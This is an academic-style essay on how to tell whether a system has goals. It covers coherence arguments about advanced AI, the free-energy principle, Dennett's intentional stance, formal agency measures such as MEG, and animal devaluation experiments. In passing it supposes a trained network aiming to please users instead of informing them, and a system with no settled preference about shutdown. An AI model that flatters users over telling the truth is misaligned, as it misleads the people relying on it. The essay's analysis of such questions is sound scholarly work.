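Expected utility theory is usually a theory of what people *should* prefer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. In AI safety, some writers have used it to forecast what advanced systems will do. Their "coherence arguments" start from the claim that an agent which can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is open to exploitation. The second premise is that a sufficiently advanced AI won't leave itself open to exploitation, and the conclusion is that it will act as an expected-utility maximiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a well-known version.

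The usual illustration is a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If she has an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She then has an apple again and three pence less.

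An agent can lose often without being exploitable. Joe Carlsmith's essay series *On expected utility* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten lives on average, so an agent that cares only about the number of lives saved will take it and save nobody 99 times out of 100. A loss counts against an agent's coherence only if the agent could have avoided it without giving up a compensating gain or chance of gain.

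Shah objects that even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion rules out no behaviour. The twitching robot already maximises a utility function over histories, and nobody can exploit it, because it has nothing that it wants to keep. Adding intelligence doesn't change this, because the robot could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but then our reason for expecting AI to have goals comes from a fact about the people who build it, not from a theorem about preferences.

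Fears about utility maximisers also concern a special class of utility functions, those that encode broad goals. Shah imagines a utility function that is slightly wrong because it assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he stubs his toe, which would not cause a catastrophe. An error about a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, might well cause one, but only in a system that already pursues broad goals.

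One response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. Richard Ngo examines this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in, but if she cares about whole histories, she may value the round trip itself, as people do when they pay for a boat trip that ends where it began.

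Ngo finds two difficulties with the restriction to states. It excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand, because the state of the world at any one moment may not show that this happened. It also fails to exclude the circular trip, because the traveller comes back older and with new memories, and so in a slightly different state. To call her incoherent, we have to decide which differences matter. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour. He later added that he was no longer confident in the definitions he had used, though he still stood by the overall argument.

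The second difficulty seems less serious than the first. We have to ignore some differences to predict anything. Economists who test GARP, for example, treat two pears on Monday as the same bundle as two pears on Tuesday. The results are informative as long as we decide how to describe the options before we see the choices. But Ngo is right that no coherence theorem determines which description to use.

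Defenders of the coherence argument reply that training tends to remove policies that go in circles. If developers reward a system for where it ends up, such policies score badly, even though they maximise some function over histories. This is a good reason to expect fewer circular trades in systems trained that way. However, it assumes that developers reward end states, and it gives less reason to expect coherence in matters that training didn't cover. A system could become efficient at earning points in its training tasks and still have no settled preference about being switched off.

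AI Impacts treats coherence as a pressure on systems, which may be too weak to matter. The pressure can change a system only if the system can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to make fixing it worthwhile, and can alter its own preferences. The system must also respond to the loss by becoming consistent. Someone who starts with an apple and pays three pence over a series of swaps to end up with an apple again could instead conclude that the money was well spent, since she wanted each swap.

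Shah's critics can still object that the twitching robot is an unlikely result of this pressure. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests that a system which becomes more coherent will usually end up as a less wasteful version of itself. If it has valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different aims wastes effort in a similar way, and would move faster in some direction if it kept one. Grace's suggestion is plausible for systems that begin with ordinary preferences about things like money or points, but it takes those preferences as given.

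Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. A utility description of the twitching robot is longer than a plain description of the twitching and predicts no better. Shoham raised the same objection to describing a light switch as an agent. For a system that pursues a goal, the utility description can be shorter than a plain description of its behaviour.

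### Whether the theorems exist

Shah grants that coherence theorems lead to expected-utility maximisation, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) denies this in *There are no coherence theorems*. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four conditions with a way of representing preferences, and does not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

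Thornley thinks advanced agents may well fail to meet the completeness condition. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still prefers neither with the extra dollar, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and we can't represent her as maximising expected utility.

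One money pump is designed to exploit such gaps. We let her either take the egg plus a dollar or move on to a second choice, between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, so she may move on. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she may then take the egg alone, in which case she has given up a dollar for nothing.

She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has turned down the egg plus a dollar, she takes the album. Thornley shows that, if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows in advance what offers are coming, this rule never requires her to act against a preference and protects her from every money pump of this kind. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but his arguments for the other three assume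 completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

Some critics answer that Thornley has defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They count any theorem showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Many theorems show this, so the essay's title is an overstatement. But the forecast about advanced AI depends on full expected-utility maximisation, and the critics' reply doesn't show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation.

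The rule does affect what we would observe. Someone who has turned down the egg plus a dollar will always choose the album over the egg alone, while someone whose first choice is between the album and the egg alone might choose either. An observer who fitted one fixed ranking to both situations could go wrong, and would predict better if she also recorded earlier offers.

### Free energy and the steam engine

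Another very broad criterion comes from neuroscience. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings over time behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. To calculate it, we need a generative model, which gives the probabilities of hidden causes and of the observations they produce, and a current estimate of the hidden causes. Free energy is then

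*F* = (the gap between the estimate and the best inference from the model) − ln *p*(observation).

The gap can't be negative, so *F* is never lower than −ln *p*(observation), which measures how surprising the observation is under the model. A system can reduce *F* by improving its estimate, or by acting so that its observations become less surprising. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both work by reducing *F*.

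James Watt's governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed, shows how broad such criteria can be. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the wheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and, through a linkage, close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in the 1990s as an example of control without representation. Its parts simply push on one another, without measuring the speed and working out a correction as a computer would.

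In 2020, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg described the same device in terms of active inference. They wrote a generative model of a steam engine and derived equations in which the governor "perceives" the engine's speed and "acts" to reduce its prediction error. In their view, the model is a description for an observer to use, and because virtually any system can be described this way, the theory is limited in what it can explain about minds.

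Such descriptions are easy to construct. A cup of tea cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. If we call the room's temperature the tea's prediction and the difference its prediction error, the tea changes in exactly the way that reduces the square of its error. This is much simpler than a full active-inference model, but in both cases, as with the utility function we built from a policy, we look at where the system is heading and label that its prediction.

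Defenders of the free-energy principle often accept that it can't be tested by itself. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which predicts an object's path only after a physicist has specified the forces on it. In the same way, testable predictions come from specific models of what a given system believes and prefers.

The paper by Wilson and colleagues shows how much those details matter. They model an agent in a T-shaped maze that can go left, go right, or go down to look at a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock. By their account, an active-inference agent always minimises expected free energy, the version of free energy used to evaluate future actions. If it behaves oddly, the fault must lie in its beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions of its model. No behaviour can therefore refute the general claim, though it can count against a specific model. For example,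 an agent that is unsure where the cheese is, dislikes shocks and believes that the cue is reliable should look at the cue first. If the agent keeps running straight into the left arm instead, that counts against the model.

The defenders also need a way to separate brains from governors. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes that the governor merely *is* a model of its environment, from an external observer's point of view, while a brain may *have* a model that it uses to make inferences. We are justified in saying that a system has a model in this stronger sense if doing so leads to testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made.

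Suppose a factory switches on a heavy machine at noon every day, which slows its steam engine. Watt's governor opens the valve only after the engine has begun to slow, however many times this has happened before. A controller that had learned the routine could open the valve a little before noon. On a day when the machine stayed off, that controller would briefly make the engine run too fast.

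## The intentional stance and formal measures built on it

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that a system is a believer in the full sense if we can reliably make many predictions about its behaviour from the intentional stance. Other researchers have since turned this idea into formulas that score a system's behaviour, which makes it easier to see how much the idea can predict.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

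Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's make-up, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner too long. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the system will behave as designed. For example, we can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer predict its behavior from its design, and we need physics again.

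Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will pursue its goals given those beliefs. Dennett's working rule is to credit the system with every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Someone who watched a friend load a gun should therefore know that it is loaded. To attribute a false belief, we need to explain how it arose, such as through a lie from somebody the person trusted. People's basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations as the evidence requires.

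The intentional stance works on a wide range of things. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats, and apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. The stance adds very little for the thermostat, since anyone who knew its design could already predict that it would turn off the boiler when the room was warm enough.

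We gain much more from the intentional stance with a chess computer, because we can expect it to avoid losing its rook even if we know nothing about its program. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says that the stance can usually eliminate "only ninety percent" of a chess player's legal moves, but that is still a great deal. If a player has 40 legal moves each turn and the stance leaves four equally likely ones, we could guess five moves in a row about once in a thousand attempts, compared with about once in a hundred million if we picked legal moves at random.

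### Are the patterns real?

Dennett calls himself a mild realist about beliefs and desires. He thinks they are patterns in behaviour that are real even though we can see them only from the intentional stance.

Dennett explains what makes a pattern real with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates runs of ten black dots and ten white dots, so the picture shows five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can instead give the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine errors, which takes about 90 bits plus a short rule. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if any description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. If printing errors flip half the dots at random, the rule for the bars no longer shortens the description, so the pattern no longer exists.

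Patterns in human behaviour also hold despite a good deal of physical variation. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett compares a Martian, who charts the physical paths people take, with an Earthling, who predicts what they will do from their beliefs and desires. If a man has promised to be home by seven, the Earthling predicts that he will be, whether he drives or catches a train because his car won't start. A Martian who had worked out every movement of the man's body could also predict his arrival, but would be amazed that the Earthling had done so with so little information.

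*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data-scientific practice complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed representations of fine-grained behaviour. We can recover every dot in his example from the rule for the bars and the list of errors, but we could not reconstruct the man's route from the fact that he wanted to be home by seven. Dennett allows for inexact descriptions that keep only the pattern we care about, but then how good a description is depends partly on which details we are willing to lose.

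### Where the goals come from

Richard Ngo objects that the intentional stance predicts well only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We have long experience of animals and of artefacts like chess computers, but a neural network with a trillion parameters is very different. We wanted to use a theory of agency to find out whether our ideas about goals extend to such a system.

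Dennett's best reply is that the stance includes a method for finding a system's goals. We attribute the desires the system ought to have given its place and purpose, so we usually have an initial guess. A biologist who discovers a new fish can assume that it wants food and safety, and revise the details if her predictions fail. We can apply the same method to a neural network, because its developers know what they rewarded during training.

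This reply often leaves us with several candidate goals. If developers reward a network whenever users approve of its answers, it might aim to inform people or to please them. Both goals lead to the same answers except when the truth is unwelcome. The natural next step is to assign a probability to each goal and update the probabilities as we observe the system's behaviour.

### Agents and devices

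Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take this step, and also allow that the system may have no goal. They call a system a "device" when we describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" when we describe it by what it optimises. We can describe any system either way, so they ask which description makes its behaviour more probable.

Each possible device assigns a probability to every action after every history. The device mixture, *M*(device), is the average of the probabilities that these devices give to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand.

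For the agent mixture, they take a set of possible goals and work out the best actions for each. They assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*. Since nobody knows how reliable the agent is, they average over all values of *ε* from 0 to 1, and then over the goals, which gives *M*(agent). If we think beforehand that the two kinds of description are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

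*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea informally with examples from Dennett. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that curve, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

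The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent takes only a short sentence, "it wants to win at Go". The network therefore counts as an agent here, though it would fail a cognitive criterion that required search. However, someone using the short description can predict the network's moves only if she can find good Go moves herself.

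This hidden work causes a problem in the most general version of the theory, where each extra bit in a description halves its prior probability. A program that works out the best action for any goal is itself a device. Adding a goal to it gives a device description of the agent that is only a fixed amount longer than the agent description, so the agent description can never be more probable by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But an agent's planning would not be penalised, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and they propose to compensate by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal.

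Their experiments use far fewer descriptions. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device can respond only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
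| Turned when it faced a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and there were more moves to explain. For random movement, the device description predicted the path better than the agent description, but both did poorly. Giving each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would have predicted the path better than either description.

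In another trial, the triangle started toward one balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. If we assume that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues also tried a model in which agents can change their goals, with changes becoming less likely over time, and the odds then favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. Allowing such changes seems reasonable because people do change their minds, but if we let goals change often enough, we could describe any path as a series of short-lived goals.

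The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so it had no goals of its own, even when the formula gave a 99.9% probability that it was an agent. Orseau and colleagues can accept this result because they define agency relative to an observer and her assumptions. A realist about goals would call the result a false positive.

### Ten moves towards a balloon

In a small case we can work out by hand, the triangle moves right ten times along an empty corridor. Each move is the single best one for reaching the red balloon. The triangle always faces an empty cell after moving right, so a device would be in the same situation every time.

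An agent that wants the red balloon makes all ten moves with probability (1 − *ε*)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of *ε*. The red balloon is one of four equally likely goals, and the other three can only add to the total, so the agent mixture gives the sequence a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/11, or about 0.023.

For devices, Orseau and colleagues treat every way of dividing the probability between the four moves as equally likely. The probability of the same move ten times is then

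3! × 10! / 13! = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

This figure depends heavily on how we define the devices. Suppose instead that a device has one default move in each situation, which could be any of the four, and departs from it with an unknown probability *ε*, just as an agent departs from its best move. The devices would then also score 1/4 × 1/11, and the probability of an agent would fall to about 0.5.

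If nothing in the corridor changes, both original descriptions predict another move to the right, the agent description with a probability of 11/12 (92%) and the device description with a probability of 11/14 (79%). But suppose the experimenter puts the red balloon behind the triangle and leaves the cell in front empty. The agent description then predicts a move to the left with a probability of 92%, while the device description still predicts a move to the right. Weighting the two by 0.87 and 0.13, we should expect the triangle to turn back with a probability of about 80%. With the favourite-move devices, that probability is about 47%. We can't determine from the first ten moves which of these forecasts to trust.

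If the experimenter puts a wall in front of the triangle instead, the original device description gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, because it contains no information about walls. The agent description still gives a definite prediction, provided the triangle knows where the balloon is. Neither description covers a triangle that heads for the balloon's old location, because that was not one of the four goals.

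Some AI safety researchers conclude that we cannot predict how an AI system will behave in circumstances unlike any we have seen from the intentional stance alone. They think we would also need to know how the system works, or what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce. Defenders of the stance reply that we can require our attributions to remain predictive in new conditions. This is sensible, but we can check whether the attributions meet that requirement only once those conditions arise.

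### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing instead of with a set of devices. Its measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is the randomness of a system's choices.

To calculate MEG, we start with a utility function *U* that the system might be maximising. For every average utility that the system could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents with varying degrees of competence, and assume as little as possible about them otherwise. We then take the one that best predicts the system's actual policy *π*, and measure how much better it does than a uniform guess:

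MEG(*π*, *U*) = max 𝔼[ Σ ( ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the most random policy gives to the system's choice *d* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of options. 𝔼 averages over the system's own behaviour, and the maximum is over the most random policies.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or its right. It sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor is the policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the mouse's score is

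0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because the same utility function predicts both behaviours equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

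The score is the average logarithm of the factor by which the goal improves on guessing. Longer tasks give more opportunities to improve on guessing, so we can't directly compare a score from one decision with a score from a hundred. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the same policies are still the most random among those that achieve equal utility.

A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. If the mouse's moves don't affect tomorrow's weather, every policy achieves the same average utility from the weather. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's moves no better than guessing.

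If we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of them for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. When they made the policy more random by raising *ε* from 0.1 to 0.5, its score fell from 2.4 to 0.2 for the environment's own reward, and from 26.1 to 2.9 for the best utility function the search found.

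The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 may arise because these policies make random moves beside the cliff as often as anywhere else, while the policies used in MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If so, a system could get a low score for its real objective just because its mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes.

MEG also depends on which outcomes we include in the utility function. If we include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, by the same construction that made the twitching robot a utility maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. We could leave out actions and include only their effects, but the system may be pursuing an effect we didn't think to include. They recommend treating a low score as a lack of evidence for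 goal-directedness, not as evidence that the system has no goal.

### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring agency always requires choices of this sort. Drawing largely on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, they say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on four choices, which together form a frame of reference.

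A system's boundary is the clearest example of a property that depends on our choices. When a person feels her way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as a change. A system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if it has to change its policy.

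Any behaviour fits some goal, just as it fits some utility function. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from numerical rewards, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. Abel and colleagues conclude from this that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

They describe their case as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work. The comparison with physics helps only up to a point, because nobody has yet found a way to convert a judgment of agency from one frame to another. In physics, whether a passenger is moving depends on whether we measure from the train or the platform, but once we have chosen, her speed is a matter of fact, and we can convert one measurement into the other.

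Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Following Dennett, they suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and some frames are worse than others by that standard. For example, the zero reward function fits every policy, but its MEG score is always 0 because it predicts nothing. The standard doesn't settle every choice of frame, since two observers may want to predict different things. But if they agree on a boundary, a set of outcomes and a test before they see the results, either can turn out to be wrong.

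### Missing cheese and other counterexamples

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge MEG by removing the cheese from the mouse's grid. Wandering at random is then as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other. They argue that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But every mouse in this grid scores 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

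A mouse that smelled cheese yesterday and is now searching every corner presumably wants cheese, but its score for getting some is still 0 because there is none. We could solve this by calculating utilities in the world as the mouse believes it to be, where there might be cheese in the next corner. Orseau and colleagues' framework allows for agents with imperfect models of their environment. But we would then have to infer the mouse's beliefs and goals from the same behaviour, and many combinations of the two would fit.

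Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move and so cannot do better or worse than random. Since it has only one option, its highest possible score is ln 1, or 0. They accept that the result about goals a system cannot affect may already cover this case.

They are less sure about a mouse in a grid where both directions lead into a black hole. The mouse scores 0 if utility depends only on whether it ends up in the hole, but it might score higher if utility also depends on the route. We should decide whether to count the route before we watch the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a measure that first estimates what a system is capable of might also help with such cases.

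A second mouse makes the calculation much harder. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The other mouse may be making similar guesses. We can treat one mouse as part of the other's environment if its habits are steady, but not if each keeps adjusting to the other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the exact calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

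The most serious problem arises with goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that always runs to the cheese gets the same score for wanting the cheese as for wanting to relieve its hunger if the two outcomes always occur together. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result for the version of MEG that searches over utility functions. If a system's actions can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, its score for the intermediate step is at least as high as its score for the outcome. So if the mouse can relieve its hunger only by eating the cheese, its score for relieving hunger cannot be higher than its score for eating the cheese, even if relieving hunger is its only goal.

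To answer this, we can separate the outcomes by feeding the mouse beforehand, swapping the cheese for another piece, or offering it cheese that it can only eat later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we could go on asking such questions about the mouse's goal forever, and that precise definitions of goals are impractical outside toy examples. But we only need to distinguish goals that would lead to different behaviour in the situations we care about, so someone setting a mousetrap doesn't have to know whether the mouse would prefer a different cheese.

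MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments show that a utility function can predict a policy better than the reward the policy maximises. They enlarged the goal region in the cliff grid from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. The policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while its score for the best utility function they found stayed between 32 and 36. With the larger region, the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. An observer who relied on the higher score would attribute too narrow a goal to the system. She would expect it to stop if someone blocked the nearest squares, but a system that valued all four would go to one of the others.

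## Animal experiments that test for beliefs and desires separately

To find out whether a system values all four goal squares or only the nearest ones, an observer can block the nearest ones and see what the system does. Psychologists have run tests of this kind on animals since the early 1980s. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and believe that pressing produces it, or it may press out of habit, because pressing has been rewarded in that box before. We can't tell which by watching it press, so experimenters change either how much the rat wants the food or whether pressing produces it, and keep the other the same.

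### The two criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if the action depends on both a belief that it causes some outcome and a current desire for that outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food should press less when it learns that pressing no longer produces food, even if it is just as hungry. It should also press less if it no longer wants the food.

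These criteria resemble Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but an animal without language can meet them. They are also meant to rule out some behaviour. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) complain that people readily use beliefs and desires to explain even a sunflower turning towards the light. They argue that a realist theory of beliefs and desires won't be credible until someone specifies when such explanations are unacceptable.

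Experimenters can check both criteria in the same animals. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned to press a lever and to push a tilting bar. The experimenters then reduced the value of one action's outcome and let the rats choose between the two actions. After retraining the rats, they weakened the link between one action and its outcome and gave them the choice again.

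### Making the food aversive

The standard test of the desire criterion is called outcome devaluation. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first successful version. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The experimenters then injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats ate the earned food, and the other group after the rats ate the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

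Each part of the design rules out another explanation. The rats did not fall ill after pressing, so the illness could not have punished the pressing itself. All of them had been ill after eating a familiar food, so a general loss of appetite or a fear of eating would have affected both groups. The lever delivered no food in the test, so a rat could not learn by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant. To press less from the start, it had to combine what it had learned about the lever with what it had since learned about the food.

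The result could still be explained without a belief about pressing. Perhaps the lever reminds the rat of the food, and is less attractive when that food is disgusting. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* develops roughly this kind of model for experiments with a single lever. In the model, the lever activates a representation of the food, and the food's current value then biases the choice of action. Dickinson and colleagues addressed the problem in 1996 by training rats to push a single pole in one direction for one food and in the other direction for another. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that used to produce it. The pole looks the same whichever way the rat is about to push it, so the sight of the pole would not explain the difference.

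Longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. In 1982 Christopher Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, although the second group had also learned to avoid the food. Before the devaluation, an observer might have thought the rats with more training wanted the food more.

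### Stored and computed values

We can describe the difference between the two groups as a difference in how they calculate the value of pressing. A habit uses a single stored number, which the animal adjusts a little after each press according to the reward it gets:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value).

Here *α* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The number summarises how well pressing has paid, but it contains no record of what the reward was. A goal-directed animal works out the value when it needs it:

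value of pressing = Σ *P*(outcome | pressing) × *u*(outcome).

The sum covers every possible outcome of pressing. The belief corresponds to *P*, the probability of the outcome if the animal presses, and the desire corresponds to *u*, how much the outcome is worth to the animal now. Computer scientists call the first method model-free and the second model-based, because the probabilities in the second make up a small world model.

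Suppose half of all presses produce a pellet worth 10 and the rest produce nothing. The stored value of pressing settles near 5, and the computed value is 0.5 × 10, also 5. If the only alternative is grooming, worth 1, both rats press.

Now we make the pellets aversive in another cage, so that each pellet is worth −4. The computed value of pressing immediately falls to 0.5 × −4, or −2, and the goal-directed rat grooms instead of pressing. The habitual rat's stored value is still 5, because it changes only when the rat presses. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no food in the test, that value falls to 4.5 after one press and 4.05 after two. It drops below 1, and the rat stops pressing, only after the sixteenth press. A habitual rat that still liked the pellets would also take sixteen presses to stop. The habit account therefore predicts that pressing will decline at the same rate whether or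 not the pellets have been made aversive, while the goal-directed account predicts a difference from the first press.

If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, a habitual rat would learn from them that pressing had become unpleasant. It would then stop pressing sooner than a rat that still liked the pellets, and we could mistake it for a goal-directed rat.

### Tasting the food in a new state

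The sum uses the food's present value, but an animal may not know that value. Heyes and Dickinson cite experiments from the late 1980s in which Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats and then made them thirsty instead. The change affected what the rats worked for only if they had previously had the chance to consume both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty, although we might expect any thirsty rat to work harder for sugar water straight away.

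Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call this process incentive learning. The rat has to eat or drink something in a given state to learn what it is worth in that state, and it then uses that value in later decisions. Balleine found the same thing with hunger in 1992. He trained rats to press for an unfamiliar food when they were full, and tested them when they were hungry. Hunger did not detectably change their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

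These results are evidence against the simpler idea that hunger or thirst directly strengthens whatever action has led to food or drink. But the belief-desire account alone doesn't predict them either, because it doesn't explain how an animal comes to want something. Adding incentive learning lets us predict more precisely which thirsty rats will change their behaviour.

### Weakening the link between pressing and food

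To test the belief criterion, experimenters leave the food as attractive as it was and change what produces it. The usual measure of the link between action and outcome, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* also uses, is

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action).

Suppose a rat has a 50% chance of a pellet in any ten-second period in which it presses, and no chance otherwise. Δ*P* is then 0.5. If the experimenter also delivers free pellets in half of the periods without a press, Δ*P* falls to 0, though food still follows pressing as often as before. A rat that presses because it believes pressing makes a difference should stop. This procedure is called contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that it typically makes the animal less likely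 to perform the action.

This result is weaker evidence than a drop in pressing after devaluation, because the animal experiences the new arrangement. A habitual rat that gets free pellets while sitting in the corner could gradually store a higher value for sitting there, and so press less without any belief about what pressing does.

Experimenters can partly solve the problem by using two rewards. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. On test days the experimenters also gave them free juice. The marmosets counted as goal-directed if they responded less when the free juice was the same as the one they were working for than when it was the other juice, which left the link between the action and its own juice intact. If free juice merely made doing nothing more rewarding, the type of juice should matter less. However, a marmoset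 that drinks a lot of one juice may also get tired of it, and then the experimenters have changed its desire as well as its belief.

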